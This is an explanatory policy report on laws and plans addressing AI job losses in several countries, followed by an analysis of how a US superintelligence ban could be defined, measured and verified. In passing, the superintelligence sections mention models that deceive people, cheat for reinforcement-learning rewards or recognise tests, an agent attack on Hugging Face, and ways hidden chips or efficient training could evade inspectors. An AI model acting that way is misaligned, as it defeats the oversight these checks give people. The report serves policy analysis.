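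In one case, a company dismissed a man who collected map data by hand. The arbitrators reasoned that the company had chosen to adopt AI to stay competitive, so it could not treat the change as beyond its control or make the worker bear the consequences.

An employer that loses such a case can owe double the normal severance. An employee with ten years' service who earns 10,000 yuan a month would normally receive 100,000 yuan. If the dismissal is unlawful, the employee can claim 200,000 yuan or ask for the job back. Employers therefore have a good reason to offer another post or negotiate a departure.

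The law does not prohibit layoffs caused by AI, however. An employer can make mass layoffs after a major technological innovation if it still has too many workers after changing their contracts. It must explain the plan to the union or all staff 30 days in advance and report it to the labour authorities. Arbitration decisions do not bind later arbitrators, although officials publish selected cases as guidance.

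### China's plan without a jobs target

The State Council published its employment plan for 2026 to 2030 on 17 June 2026. The plan sets no target for new urban jobs, whereas the previous one set a target of more than 55 million over five years. In the new plan, the council promises steady growth in urban employment and effective control of unemployment, and treats avoiding mass unemployment as a minimum requirement.

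VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc xây dựng cơ chế đánh giá tác động của AI* interprets the missing target as caution about a labour market that is hard to predict. AI may be part of the reason, but China's working-age population is also shrinking, so the country needs fewer new jobs. The lack of a numerical target will also make it harder to show in 2030 that the plan failed.

The plan is more specific about measurement. Officials will track how AI creates and eliminates jobs, and they want to use records of industrial electricity use, social insurance and mobile payments to follow the labour market. The Next Web's *China’s new five-year plan makes tracking AI’s hit to jobs a national* calls the monitoring a political hedge behind China's AI build-out. These records could reveal a sudden change within weeks, but they wouldn't show whether AI had caused it. Electricity records could also miss job losses,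 because a factory that replaced its clerks with software might use as much electricity as before.

An earlier plan, which a State Council group approved on 30 April, requires employment impact assessments for major projects and policies, according to ECNS's *Action plan unveiled to stabilize employment* (2026). It also directs state-owned companies to recruit more graduates than they did the year before, as a record 12.7 million people are due to leave college in 2026. This hiring measure is one of the few anywhere that directly create openings for young people, although the government adopted it because of trade wars and weak demand as well as AI.

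### Bills in the US Congress

Between March 2025 and March 2026, members of Congress introduced six bills that explicitly aim to assess or address AI's effects on the labour market, according to GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*. They include the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act and the Workforce of the Future Act of 2025. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will expire.

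The PREPARE Act would improve the government's own research. The Machine Herald (2026), an automated news site, lists two Republican and two Democratic senators as sponsors. They want the Labor Department to recruit about 20 AI experts and set up a research hub, which would run pilot projects to collect data on the occupations that AI affects most. Companies could volunteer anonymous data on how their staff use AI, which payroll records don't show.

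The bill would also fund prize competitions. One would have $7 million over five years to reward better ways to test whether AI can automate or assist with particular tasks, according to Nextgov's *AI’s impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025). Another would reward accurate short-term forecasts of AI's effects on jobs. Anyone can check such forecasts within months, so policymakers could learn whose predictions to trust before making an expensive decision.

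PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Aims to Map AI’s Impact on US Workforce* reports that expert witnesses largely endorsed the bill's focus on data. Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center asked Congress to settle on common definitions of AI adoption. Without them, one agency might count a firm that uses a spam filter as an AI adopter, while another might count only firms that use AI agents.

Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Mark Warner introduced the Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the results, according to ESG Dive. The reports would be quarterly and would also cover new roles and retraining, according to Print & Promo Marketing's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Transparency on AI-Driven Job Losses*. Built In describes the bill as still in its earliest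 stages.

A mandatory report would cover companies that never announce their layoffs, so it would be more complete than the Challenger count. But employers would still have to decide which cuts AI had caused. If a bank adopts AI in the same month it loses a large client, it could honestly blame either for the jobs it cuts. Experts have also warned that vague corporate language and unclear definitions could make the act hard to enforce.

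### What New York learned by asking

New York requires many businesses with at least 50 full-time employees to give 90 days' notice of a mass layoff. Since March 2025, the notice form has included a checkbox for employers to indicate whether technological innovation or automation is a cause. Employers that tick it must also name the technology, such as AI or robots.

No employer had ticked the box on New York's layoff notices by early 2026, although companies including Amazon and Goldman Sachs had filed notices. Over the same period, employers across the country publicly attributed tens of thousands of job cuts to AI. Some of those cuts took place outside New York or were too small to require a notice, but that probably doesn't explain why no employer ticked the box.

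Companies may have been more willing to attribute layoffs to AI when talking to investors than on a state form, or they may have believed AI was only a minor cause. Officials can't tell which from the form, because the state relies on the employer's own judgement. The Clarity Act could have the same problem unless Congress defined an AI-related layoff and gave officials a way to check the answers, such as comparing a company's reports with its statements to shareholders.

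### Federal help for displaced workers

President Trump's administration has also taken steps without Congress. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told the Labor Department to create an AI Workforce Research Hub and to use available discretionary money to quickly retrain people displaced by AI. The PREPARE Act would establish a similar hub by law, making it harder for a later president to close. In August 2025, the Labor Department encouraged states to spend existing training funds on AI skills.

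Darrell West of Brookings doubts that the Trump administration is serious about retraining. He told Garekar that it had done little to encourage retraining and had cut federal programmes that teach workers new skills. The trade adjustment programme, which offered retraining and wage insurance, stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022, before Trump returned to office. Congress has not revived it.

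Bigger plans are still proposals. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants higher taxes on corporations, capital gains and AI infrastructure such as data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed an American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would give the public a stake in AI companies. An American who loses a job to AI today therefore depends mainly on ordinary unemployment insurance and whatever training the state offers.

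### The Philippine bill on AI layoffs

In the Philippines, Senator Erwin Tulfo has filed Senate Bill 2563, which would set conditions on replacing workers with AI. Employers would have to show that they were adopting AI in good faith and for a legitimate economic reason, and that they had no reasonable alternative to dismissing people. They would also have to try retraining workers first and choose fairly whom to dismiss, SunStar reports.

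Under the labour department's 2015 rules, employers who replace workers with labour-saving machinery must already meet similar tests, including good faith, fair selection and the lack of an alternative. Tulfo would write the conditions into the Labor Code and apply them explicitly to AI.

The bill's larger changes are to notice and pay. An employer that brings in labour-saving machinery must currently give one month's notice and pay at least a month's salary for each year of service. The bill would require six months' notice to the labour department and two months' salary for each year.

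Suppose a clerk with six years' service earns 25,000 pesos a month, and software could do her work for 5,000. The bill would raise her severance from 150,000 pesos to 300,000. If the employer had not planned ahead, the longer notice period would also delay its savings of 20,000 pesos a month by another five months. Replacing her would then cost 250,000 pesos more, or about a year's savings. The employer would probably still replace her, but it might keep her if the software cost 22,000 pesos a month.

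The bill could fail to cover many of the people most at risk. More than a million Filipinos work in call centres and other outsourced services, often for foreign clients. If an American bank replaces a Philippine call centre with a chatbot, the call centre would lay people off because it had lost business, not because it had introduced AI itself, and could owe them much less severance than the bill provides.

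### Britain, India and Singapore

Britain has made it more expensive to rush large layoffs. Before dismissing 100 or more people at one workplace, an employer must consult their representatives for at least 45 days. In April 2026, the Employment Rights Act 2025 doubled the maximum penalty for failing to consult properly, from 90 to 180 days' pay per worker. For 1,000 call-centre staff on £25,000 a year, the penalty could reach about £12 million. Consultation gives workers time to propose alternatives, though the employer doesn't have to keep anyone.

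In January 2026 the British government set up a unit to study AI and the future of work and promised to help 10 million workers learn AI skills by 2030. That target counts people who receive training, so the government could meet it without helping anyone find a job.

India has made it easier to dismiss workers but requires employers to put money towards their reskilling. Under the Industrial Relations Code, which took effect in November 2025, factories, mines and plantations need government permission for layoffs only if they have at least 300 workers, up from 100. Employers must also pay 15 days' wages into a reskilling fund for each worker they retrench, which then goes to the worker. A person who earned 20,000 rupees a month would get about 10,000, which might pay for a short course but not for full retraining in a new career. The permission rule doesn't cover software companies' offices,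 where AI may threaten more jobs than in factories.

Singapore had no regular unemployment benefit until April 2025. It now pays up to S$6,000 (about US$4,600) over six months to people who lose a job involuntarily and had earned an average of S$5,000 a month or less. The scheme covers layoffs of any kind, and recipients have to look for work or take other approved steps, such as training or career coaching. People aged 40 or over can also get up to S$3,000 a month while they take certain full-time courses.

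### Rules for AI and rules for every layoff

Governments have mostly used AI-specific measures to assess the effects on jobs, encourage voluntary action or count job losses. Most of the rules that protect workers or pay them apply to layoffs of any kind.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Specific to AI? | What it does to jobs or workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: 18 guidelines | Issued October 2026 | Yes | Tells officials to assess risks and help displaced workers; encourages notice |
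| China: Labour Contract Law | In force | No | Restricts dismissal |
| United States: PREPARE and Clarity Acts | Introduced in 2025 | Yes | Would measure AI's effects |
| New York: question on layoff notices | In force since March 2025 | Partly | Records the reasons employers give |
| Philippines: Senate Bill 2563 | Filed | Yes | Would restrict dismissal and raise severance |
| Britain: higher penalty for failing to consult | In force since April 2026 | No | Slows large layoffs |
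| India: Industrial Relations Code | In force since November 2025 | No | Eases layoffs at some worksites; pays workers afterwards |
| Singapore: jobseeker payments | In force since April 2025 | No | Supports workers afterwards |

General rules, like wage insurance for all displaced workers, don't require anyone to prove that AI caused a layoff. But under the Philippine bill, an employer could avoid the extra severance by giving another reason for the layoff. New York's experience suggests that employers are reluctant to name AI in official documents even when doing so costs them nothing, and they would be more reluctant if it doubled the severance they owed.

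None of these measures has yet been shown to reduce AI displacement or help the people displaced recover. Most are less than two years old, several are still bills, and their effects would be hard to separate from those of the wider economy. The British and Singaporean schemes should eventually provide useful evidence. Researchers could compare Singaporeans who earned just under S$5,000 a month with those who earned just over that, as Hyman and his colleagues compared workers on either side of the age limit for American wage insurance.

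Restrictions on dismissal also don't help people who were never hired. So far, the strongest signs of AI displacement are among young people who can't get a first job in an exposed occupation. If rules like those in the Philippine bill make employers more cautious about hiring, young people could be worse off. Singapore's jobseeker payments don't cover people who have never worked. China offers graduates training and more places at state-owned companies, but its youth unemployment rate shows that many still need work.

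## Whether a limit on superintelligence could be defined and enforced

Unlike a company's promise, which can be vague, a criminal law has to make clear what it prohibits. To enforce a limit on superintelligence, officials would need a definition of it, a way to measure whether a system meets that definition, and a way to catch anyone who builds such a system in secret.

### What the Sanders–Casar Act would ban

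The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have described the ban in two ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary dated 3 September 2026, before the bill was ready, applied the ban to systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. When they introduced the bill on 23 September, their press release, reprinted by Orlando Advocate, described a system that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Both versions also cover a system able to disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. A court would apply the text of the bill rather than either description, and the Los Angeles Times account of the bill also uses "exceeds".

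The wording could decide whether companies may keep selling their current models. Claude Fable 5.2 might well meet the earlier definition, since an older model, GPT-5.4, already matched or beat professionals on most of a set of common workplace tasks. Anthropic could argue that Fable doesn't meet the later definition because it fails more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Neither definition makes clear which humans to compare a model with. Fable probably answers questions about law and medicine better than the average adult, but it can't do everything a good lawyer or doctor does.

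A system superhuman only in mathematics would fall outside the later definition, because mathematics is one domain. Under the earlier definition, a prosecutor could argue that algebra, geometry and statistics are a broad range of tasks, though the argument would be weak. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for about twenty years without endangering anyone.

A large team of ordinary agents is harder to classify. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each about as capable as a competent office worker. No single agent exceeds people at anything, but by working day and night, the team puts in more hours in a week than one person does in 80 years. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July coordinated through a shared message board, and Sen. Bernie Sanders's office put their number at more than 1,000. If a court treated each agent as a separate system, the team could escape the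 ban no matter how much its agents could do together.

The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the abilities to modify their own functions, deceive people and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi*, a Turkish news report, adds the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research.

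| Case | "Match or exceed" (3 September) | "Exceeds" across most domains (23 September) | Precursor characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current frontier model | Probably covered | Probably not covered yet | Probably covered |
| Superhuman only in mathematics | Probably not covered | Not covered | Covered if it greatly speeds up AI research |
| Large team of ordinary agents | Depends on whether the team is one system | Depends on whether the team is one system | Probably covered |

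*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Current models can deceive people, and Anthropic says AI already speeds up its research dramatically. Caleb Max, who heads the National AI Association and favours business-friendly rules, told reporters that some executives could say they had already passed the bill's threshold, which would make the bill a ban on AI in practice. The sponsors could answer that they want to stop dangerous systems before they become superintelligent, but they would then need to say how much deception or research ability is too much.

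ControlAI, which campaigns for AI safeguards, praised the sponsors for defining superintelligence partly by its ability to overpower the government, because this means Congress doesn't have to predict how such a system would work. But no official could safely test that ability. A regulator would have to infer it from tests of hacking, persuasion and planning, and a jury might have to decide whether the inference was right.

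Max also called the penalties badly defined and probably unconstitutional. American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague to give people fair warning, and the phrase "most domains" is clearly open to that challenge. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, prison sentences would apply to people who recklessly broke certain provisions, roughly meaning that they knew of a serious risk and ignored it. This would protect an engineer who had no reason to expect a dangerous result. But developers often don't know what a model can do until they have trained it, so a ban on development needs a measure that can be applied before then.

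### Perplexity as a measure

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and that the idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

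A language model reads a text piece by piece and gives a probability to everything that might come next. Suppose the pieces are whole words, and a model gave the next four words of a test text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Multiplied together, these make 1/256. The fourth root of that is 1/4, and perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average the model was as unsure as someone choosing between four equally likely words. A better model that gave each of the four words a probability of 1/2 would score 2, and a perfect one would score 1. For a text of *N* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, where *n* = *N*:

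perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

Perplexity takes little computation to measure. It also falls fairly smoothly as developers use more data and computing power, so they can often predict it before a training run ends. A company could therefore stop before it reached a limit, which few other tests allow. Companies would have to use the same secret test text. They would also need a common unit, because models divide text into different pieces and scores per piece aren't comparable between them.

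Human performance is not a useful threshold on this measure, though. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next piece of text than a small version of GPT-3, which was far from able to do an office job. A limit on how far AI may exceed people at predicting text would therefore have to be a score that researchers had linked to more worrying abilities.

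Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, published the company's perplexity figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate. But he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

Two models can predict text equally well even if only one has learned to run a long project with software tools. A prediction score also doesn't measure what a model gains from more time to think or from working in a team.

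The measure could be easy to game. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 every time. Its developer could flatten the probabilities so that the correct word gets only 1/4 but is still the model's first choice. Perplexity would double from 2 to 4, while the model could still write the same answers. An inspector might detect this with full access to the model, but not from the score alone.

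A cap on prediction would also give companies a reason to shift computing power to reinforcement learning. Models trained this way may learn to cheat for the reward, so the limit could encourage a more dangerous kind of progress than the kind it slowed. Perplexity is a poor choice as the only limit, but it might still be useful as a warning sign, because a sharp improvement would suggest that a company had made a large advance.

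### Computing power and tested abilities

Under the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill, whether the temporary pause covers a model depends on how much computing power was used to train it. The bill generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) calculations, and the head of the new department would adjust the number each year. The Standard reports that during the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system. Unless officials made an exception, the ban would also stop a company from retraining a model to fix a dangerous fault.

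Anyone can estimate how many calculations a training run will take from the number of chips and how long they run. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many AI companies have used, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in training, so 10,000 of them would reach 10²⁵ in about a month. A company can therefore know before it starts whether it will pass the threshold, and officials can check its claim the same way.

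The threshold of 10²⁵ calculations is low by current standards. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The European Union uses the same threshold, but mainly to decide which models carry extra safety duties for their developers. A pause at that level would cover many models that nobody thinks could overthrow a government. A much higher threshold would exempt those models but would be more likely to miss a dangerous model trained efficiently.

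The main weakness of any fixed computing threshold is that algorithms become more efficient. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, the department would have to lower its threshold by about 65% a year to keep covering models of the same ability. After four years, a threshold of 10²⁵ would have to fall to about 1.6 × 10²³, an amount of computing that many universities and ordinary companies could afford.

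Tests of ability avoid this problem because they measure what a model can do, however cheaply someone built it. They could distinguish the mathematics system from one that can hack a power company. But testers can't start until the model exists, may miss an ability that appears only with better tools, and may get a misleading result if the model recognises the test. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, wants Congress to consider proposals for independent verification organisations, which could reveal more about companies' safety practices. Independent testers would be more trustworthy than a company's own, but they would face the same technical difficulties.

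The two kinds of limit work best at different times, so officials could use computing power to decide which training runs to watch, and tests during and after training to decide whether a company may continue. This approach would still miss a dangerous model that someone built with little computing power, and it would require more judgement from officials than a fixed limit on computing power does.

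### What inspectors could check

In the United States, inspectors could start with the companies' own records. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide) reports that a proposed department could inspect powerful models before release and order companies to disconnect dangerous ones from the internet, modify them or make them inoperable. An agreement with China would need checks that work even when one government suspects the other of lying.

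Large training runs leave physical traces. Only a few companies make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count chips at the factory, record who bought them and later visit the buyers' data centres to check that the chips were still there. The largest data centres draw a gigawatt or more of power, and a gigawatt is about what 800,000 American homes use. Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but the images don't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

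In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit described a way to check how a developer trained a model. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training and record the data and instructions it used between them. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random, repeat that part of the training and see whether they got the same result. If the developer had falsified the record for 50 of 1,000 intervals, inspectors who checked 60 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false interval. They would not have to repeat the whole training run, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

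The method works only for chips that inspectors know about. If a company hid a tenth of its chips in another building, accurate records for the rest would show nothing wrong. Inspectors therefore need a full count of chips, which would be hard to start now because companies already own millions of them and smugglers have moved some across borders.

Researchers who want to prevent superintelligence have drafted an international agreement based on checks of this kind. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of training, tracks AI chips and verifies how their owners use them. People could keep using current, safe AI. Members would also ban research that moves towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect.

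### What could escape

The research ban would be the hardest part of that draft to enforce, and the agreement would depend on it more each year. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that limits become harder to enforce as models get cheaper applies here. A group with 1,000 H100 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ calculations in less than ten months, using about as much electricity as 1,200 homes. Satellites would be unlikely to detect it. If the computation needed for the same result kept halving every eight months, about 125 chips would be enough two years later.

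To stop researchers from developing more efficient training methods, governments would have to restrict what they may study and publish. Such a method may be a few pages of code on one person's laptop. Inspectors could interview staff and reward whistleblowers, but an authoritarian government could punish anyone who talked. Any government could also misuse the power to watch scientists.

Limits on chips would slow secret research, however, because researchers usually need many experiments to find out which ideas work at a large scale. So the draft agreement might delay superintelligence by years without preventing it for good. That would satisfy people who want time for safety research, but not those who want a permanent ban.

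Open-weight models, which anyone can download and change, are a separate problem. A regulator can order a company to switch off a model on its own servers, but can't recall copies from thousands of private computers. Even a model with a trillion adjustable numbers can fit on a portable drive. Users can also remove safeguards and add new tools or training. A limit would therefore have to apply before a developer published the model, and one country outside the agreement could still publish such a model for everyone.

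Sanders compares an agreement on AI with nuclear arms control during the Cold War, according to Global News. A 1987 missile treaty is a good precedent for intrusive checks. Under it, American inspectors were stationed outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. The comparison works better for chips and data centres than for the models they produce, because models, unlike missiles, can be copied as files.

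### China's computing power and its models

One of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026). The November estimate compares Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. A training run that took a month at Colossus 2 would take more than 14 months at Horinger, if both sites used their capacity equally well.

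The estimate compares two sites, so it doesn't measure the gap between the two countries. Chinese companies can also divide work between data centres or rent computers abroad.

The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap between the two countries' data centres. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open models on one index on 3 December.

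Opponents of a pause can point to that short lag. If Chinese companies have stayed within months of the leaders with less computing power, they might use an American pause to catch up, and Huawei will probably make more chips each year. Supporters can reply that the 7% would make it hard for Chinese companies to race far ahead if the United States slowed down, especially if it kept restricting chip exports, as the Sanders–Casar Act envisages. China's government might also prefer an agreement to a race in which it has fewer chips.

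Both sides need to explain why a large gap in computing power has led to a small gap in ability. Part of the reason is probably that following is easier than leading. Developers who are behind can read published research and train their models on a stronger model's answers (distillation). To the extent that Chinese progress depends on American models, a pause in the United States would slow China too. Nobody knows by how much, because Chinese companies also do original research and would have more reason to do it if American models stopped improving.

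### What the two governments want

At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI". He also promised to encourage superintelligence, but he was speaking about AI in general, so he may not have considered a limit on systems that exceed people in most domains. His policy still leaves little room for such a limit. The Standard reports that his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, although it includes measures against national security risks.

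China's government has called for more international cooperation on AI, which is different from asking for a ban. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, and the government has talked about safety while also planning to spread the technology to poorer countries. President Xi Jinping visited Washington in the week of Trump's speech, and the two leaders reportedly agreed that safety measures are necessary, but this does not commit either of them to accept inspectors.

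Some Americans would start with less than a ban. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wanted an "enforceable, verifiable" deal but did not endorse the Sanders–Casar ban. Inspections would be useful even without a limit, because each country could learn whether the other was as close to superintelligence as it feared. The two countries could also test the inspection methods before relying on them to enforce a ban.

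Casar's bill would mandate a pause in the United States without waiting for an international agreement. Roll Call reports that the technology industry and others have objected to this approach.

### What one company's delay achieves

Anthropic's decision to delay its next main training run by at least six weeks shows how little one company can do alone. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks.

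Anthropic is delaying one large training run but continuing its smaller-scale research. It can use any improved methods from that research when the run begins, so it may recover some of the lost time. Its competitors also keep working, and one of them might reach a dangerous ability first.

A rough calculation, separate from the AI Futures Project's model, gives a similar figure. Suppose Anthropic does a third of the world's work towards dangerous capabilities, and the delay slows Anthropic's share by a fifth. Over 42 days, the world loses 42 × 1/3 × 1/5, or 2.8 days of progress. If every leading company stopped all such work for six weeks, dangerous capabilities would arrive about six weeks later.

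The estimate of two to three days covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive, and the delay could matter in other ways. Anthropic could use the six weeks to fix a security flaw that would have let someone steal its next model. The delay might also persuade other companies to delay too, although a competitor could just as easily use the time to get ahead.

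## When acting early is worth the cost

A government that waits to act on AI can make a better-informed choice later, but by then its choice may do less good. People who agree on how likely a harm is can therefore still disagree about when to act.

### The value of delay

Option value is the benefit of waiting to learn more before making a choice that is hard to undo. Arrow and Fisher developed the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) for decisions about wild land.

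Suppose a government can flood a valley for a dam now or decide in ten years. From then on, the dam would be worth 50, and the untouched valley would be worth either 20 or 80, with equal chances. On average the valley is worth 50, the same as the dam, so a planner who looked only at averages would see no reason to wait. But a government that waits can build the dam if the valley turns out to be worth 20 and keep the valley if it turns out to be worth 80. It ends up with 50 or 80, an average of 65. The extra 15 is the option value. If *D* is the later value of the dam, *V* that of the valley, and E means the average over what might happen:

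option value = E[max(*D*, *V*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*V*])

The value of waiting to learn more can't be negative, but it can be smaller than the cost of delay. If the dam would earn more than 15 in the first ten years, the government should build it now. Fisher (1997) adds in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that delay has this value only if the decision maker learns something by waiting and can still choose afterwards.

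Some harms from AI are hard to undo, such as losing a trade at 55. Opponents of early AI rules can argue that a licensing system is also hard to abolish, so Congress should learn more before creating one. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes that it may be impossible to recover either the benefits a decision destroys or the money spent on a policy. Option value, the benefit of keeping choices open, is therefore a reason to prefer whichever choice is easier to reverse, which may be a policy or the lack of one.

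### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described how waiting to act on a new technology can remove the options that waiting was meant to preserve. When a technology is new, people could easily change it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, control "has become costly and slow", as Collingridge wrote in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

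A firm testing AI agents in its call centre can drop them within a week. Once it has dismissed the staff, closed the office and rebuilt its software around the agents, going back could take years.

Collingridge proposed keeping technology controllable rather than trying to predict everything. He suggested keeping several technical options available and choosing systems that still work tolerably when people make mistakes. A hospital could follow this advice by keeping enough radiologists to manage without its AI software, though it would have to pay their salaries.

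The dilemma applies to steering AI and limiting superintelligence. It matters much less for unemployment benefits, because a government can raise or cut them without changing the technology.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a shock has probability *p* and would cost a country 100 if the government did nothing. The government could instead act now, perhaps by paying for large training programmes, or prepare, perhaps by modernising the benefits system.

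| Policy | Cost now | Extra cost if the shock comes | Loss that remains if the shock comes | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | 0 | 40 | 10 + 40*p* |
| Prepare | 2 | 8 | 50 | 2 + 58*p* |
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 70 | 80*p* |

If the shock has a 20% chance of happening, acting costs 18 on average, waiting costs 16, and preparing costs 13.6. Waiting is cheapest when the chance is below about 9%, preparing is cheapest between about 9% and 44%, and acting is cheapest above 44%.

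Someone who thinks the chance is 10% and someone who thinks it is 40% should both prepare, despite their very different views of AI. Evermore (2026) similarly argues in *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* that policymakers can act without knowing the scale or pace of displacement. That is true within the range where preparing is cheapest, but the range depends on the other numbers, which people also dispute.

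| Changed assumption | Who might make it | Wait | Prepare | Act now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | Below 9% | 9% to 44% | Above 44% |
| Late help works better (waiting leaves 50) | Cochrane, who would respond in real time | Below 50% | Never | Above 50% |
| Late help works worse (waiting leaves 90) | Korinek and Agrawal, who fear arriving too late | Below 5% | 5% to 44% | Above 44% |
| Early action misses its target (acting leaves 60) | Smith, who doubts that anyone can steer AI | Below 9% | Above 9% | Never |
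| Preparation mostly fails (preparing leaves 65) | Someone who distrusts government agencies | Below 25% | Never | Above 25% |

McAfee's preference for building the capacity to respond depends on the last row being wrong.

The example leaves out the possibility of learning more before the shock. Suppose a perfectly reliable warning came early enough for the government to take the same measures it could take now. The government would spend the 10 only if the shock was coming, so its expected cost would be 50*p*. If the chance of a shock is 20%, that is 10, compared with 13.6 for preparing without a warning. The government should therefore be willing to pay up to 3.6 for the warning. Real warnings are less useful, since researchers needed more than two and a half years to notice the shortfall in young people's jobs.

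### How quickly governments have responded

The pandemic is the best recent test of a late response. The number of people claiming unemployment benefits rose from 2 million in February 2020 to 30 million in May, according to *Lessons Learned from Expanded Unemployment Insurance during COVID-19* (Ganong, Greig and colleagues, 2022). In late March, Congress approved an extra $600 a week in benefits. Most states had started paying it by mid-April, according to *Where's that extra $600 in unemployment aid* (Rugaber and Haigh, 2020).

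Self-employed people waited longer because states had to build a new programme for them. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Administrative Failures Plague State Unemployment Insurance Programs* says 12 states ran their systems on COBOL, a programming language about 60 years old, and Colorado had only one programmer to maintain its system before the crisis. The delays hurt local businesses as well as the unemployed. Navarrete's *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (2026) estimates that card spending in states with antiquated systems fell by 2.8 percentage points relative to other states.

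The old computers were also one reason the supplement was a flat $600 a week. Forty-seven Republican senators had voted to cap benefits at a person's previous pay, but states said they would need six to eight months to do this, according to the Senate Republican Policy Committee's *Helping Unemployed Americans* (2020). With the flat supplement, someone who had earned $500 a week and qualified for a regular benefit of $250 received $850, or 170% of their old pay. Ganong and colleagues put the median share of old pay replaced at 145%.

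Many states relaxed their checks so they could pay people quickly. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance*, a 2023 report from Congress's watchdog agency, estimates that fraud accounted for $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of benefits paid. The Labor Department thought the estimate was probably too high. By March 2023, states had reported recovering only $1.2 billion of fraudulent payments. If spending $10 billion on better systems beforehand had prevented even a fifth of the fraud, it would have saved $20 billion by the lower estimate.

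Despite the waste, expanded benefits lowered the official poverty rate by 1.4 percentage points in 2020, according to an estimate cited by Ganong and colleagues. So Cochrane is partly right that a government can help people after the harm begins, at least with cash. But the pandemic closed businesses nationwide within weeks, and the cause was clear. Congress would probably take longer to respond if job losses came gradually and economists disagreed about whether AI caused them.

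The response to Chinese imports was much worse. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local areas of the United States between 1990 and 2007. For each extra $1,000 of exposure to these imports per worker, yearly household wage income fell by about $549 per adult, while government payments of all kinds rose by about $58 per person. Only 23 cents of that $58 came from trade adjustment assistance, the programme meant for people who lost jobs to imports.

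Congress had prepared in a sense, because the programme had existed since 1962. But in a commentary carried by Mint, Glenn Hubbard and Luke Pardue say strict eligibility rules limited use of its wage insurance. Congress didn't open the programme to workers in service industries until 2009, after most of the damage was done. Economic Security Project's *Shaping Markets* draws the lesson that help with AI job loss should match the scale of the disruption and arrive quickly. A programme that exists but turns most people away belongs in the table's row for preparation that mostly fails.

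### Whether early measures can be removed

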